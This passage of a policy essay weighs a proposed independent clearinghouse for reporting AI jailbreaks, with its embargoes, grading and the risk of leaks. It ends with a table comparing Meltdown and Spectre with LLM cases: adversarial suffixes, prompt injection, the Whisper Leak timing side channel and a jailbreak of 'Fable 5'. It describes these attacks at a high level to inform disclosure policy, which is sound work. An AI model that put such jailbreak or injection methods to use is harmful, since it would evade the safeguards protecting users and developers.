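Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over more of the process. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports on one published scale. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a short embargo, and help the developers share defences. Developers would pay finders a reward, and the finders could then publish. The organisation would also publish statistics on each model.

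Longpre and colleagues raised the serious objection that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing no reports, but a clearinghouse that hosted jailbreak collections for its members could not do so. Project Zero's reasons for refusing to share reports with third parties also apply, since every additional recipient may leak them.

It would be awkward to decide which developers to include. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws that Fable 5 did, so a jailbreak might well work on Chinese models too. Telling their developers about it would be sensible for safety but would probably cause the kind of row that Intel faced for telling Lenovo and Alibaba. Developers may also hesitate to join a scheme that sends every report to governments, after the American government used one report to force two models offline.

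A single severity scale would not settle disputes like the one over Fable 5 without independent tests, so a clearinghouse would need its own testers. If the developers fund the clearinghouse, it will also have to show that they don't influence the grades.

The proposal is most persuasive on publicity. A clearinghouse that published each developer's response times could have put pressure on the providers that did nothing about Whisper Leak, as Project Zero does with software vendors.

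These objections are weaker if the body starts by only counting, grading and retesting jailbreaks, because it would then need little confidential information and no new powers. It could later begin warning developers, first about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since a finder bound to one company may be unable to warn the others.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the two processor flaws with the four cases from language models.

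| Case | Cause | Who heard first | Secrecy | Mitigation | Variants | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Processor passes on a forbidden value before acting on the failed check | Chip makers, then selected customers | 216 days, ended six days early | Kernel page-table isolation | L1TF, MDS, Downfall | Original attack fails on redesigned chips |
| Spectre | Processor runs ahead on wrong predictions and leaves traces | The same companies; x86 Linux maintainers 13 days before publication | 216 days, ended six days early | Retpoline and its successors, site isolation | Retbleed, Inception, Interrupt Injection and others | Cause remains |
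| Adversarial suffixes and other jailbreaks | Uncertain; perhaps patterns in shared training data | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta | A few days | Training, classifiers, account bans | Tens to hundreds in some models | Cause remains; attacks on the best-defended subjects take longer |
| Prompt injection | Model reads instructions and data in one sequence | OpenAI | 142 days, though others published first | Training, filters, limits on what the model can do | EchoLeak, Comet and others | Cause remains; OpenAI doubts a full solution |
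| Whisper Leak | Packet sizes and timing follow the text of streamed answers | Up to 28 providers | 130 to 159 days | Padding, batching | Attacks on timing and on other companies' apps | Smaller leak at some providers, no known change at others |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Filters cannot reliably tell repair work from an attack | Anthropic, then the US government | Days | New classifier | Anthropic expects more | Model back on sale; classifier stops over 99% of attempts with the reported technique |
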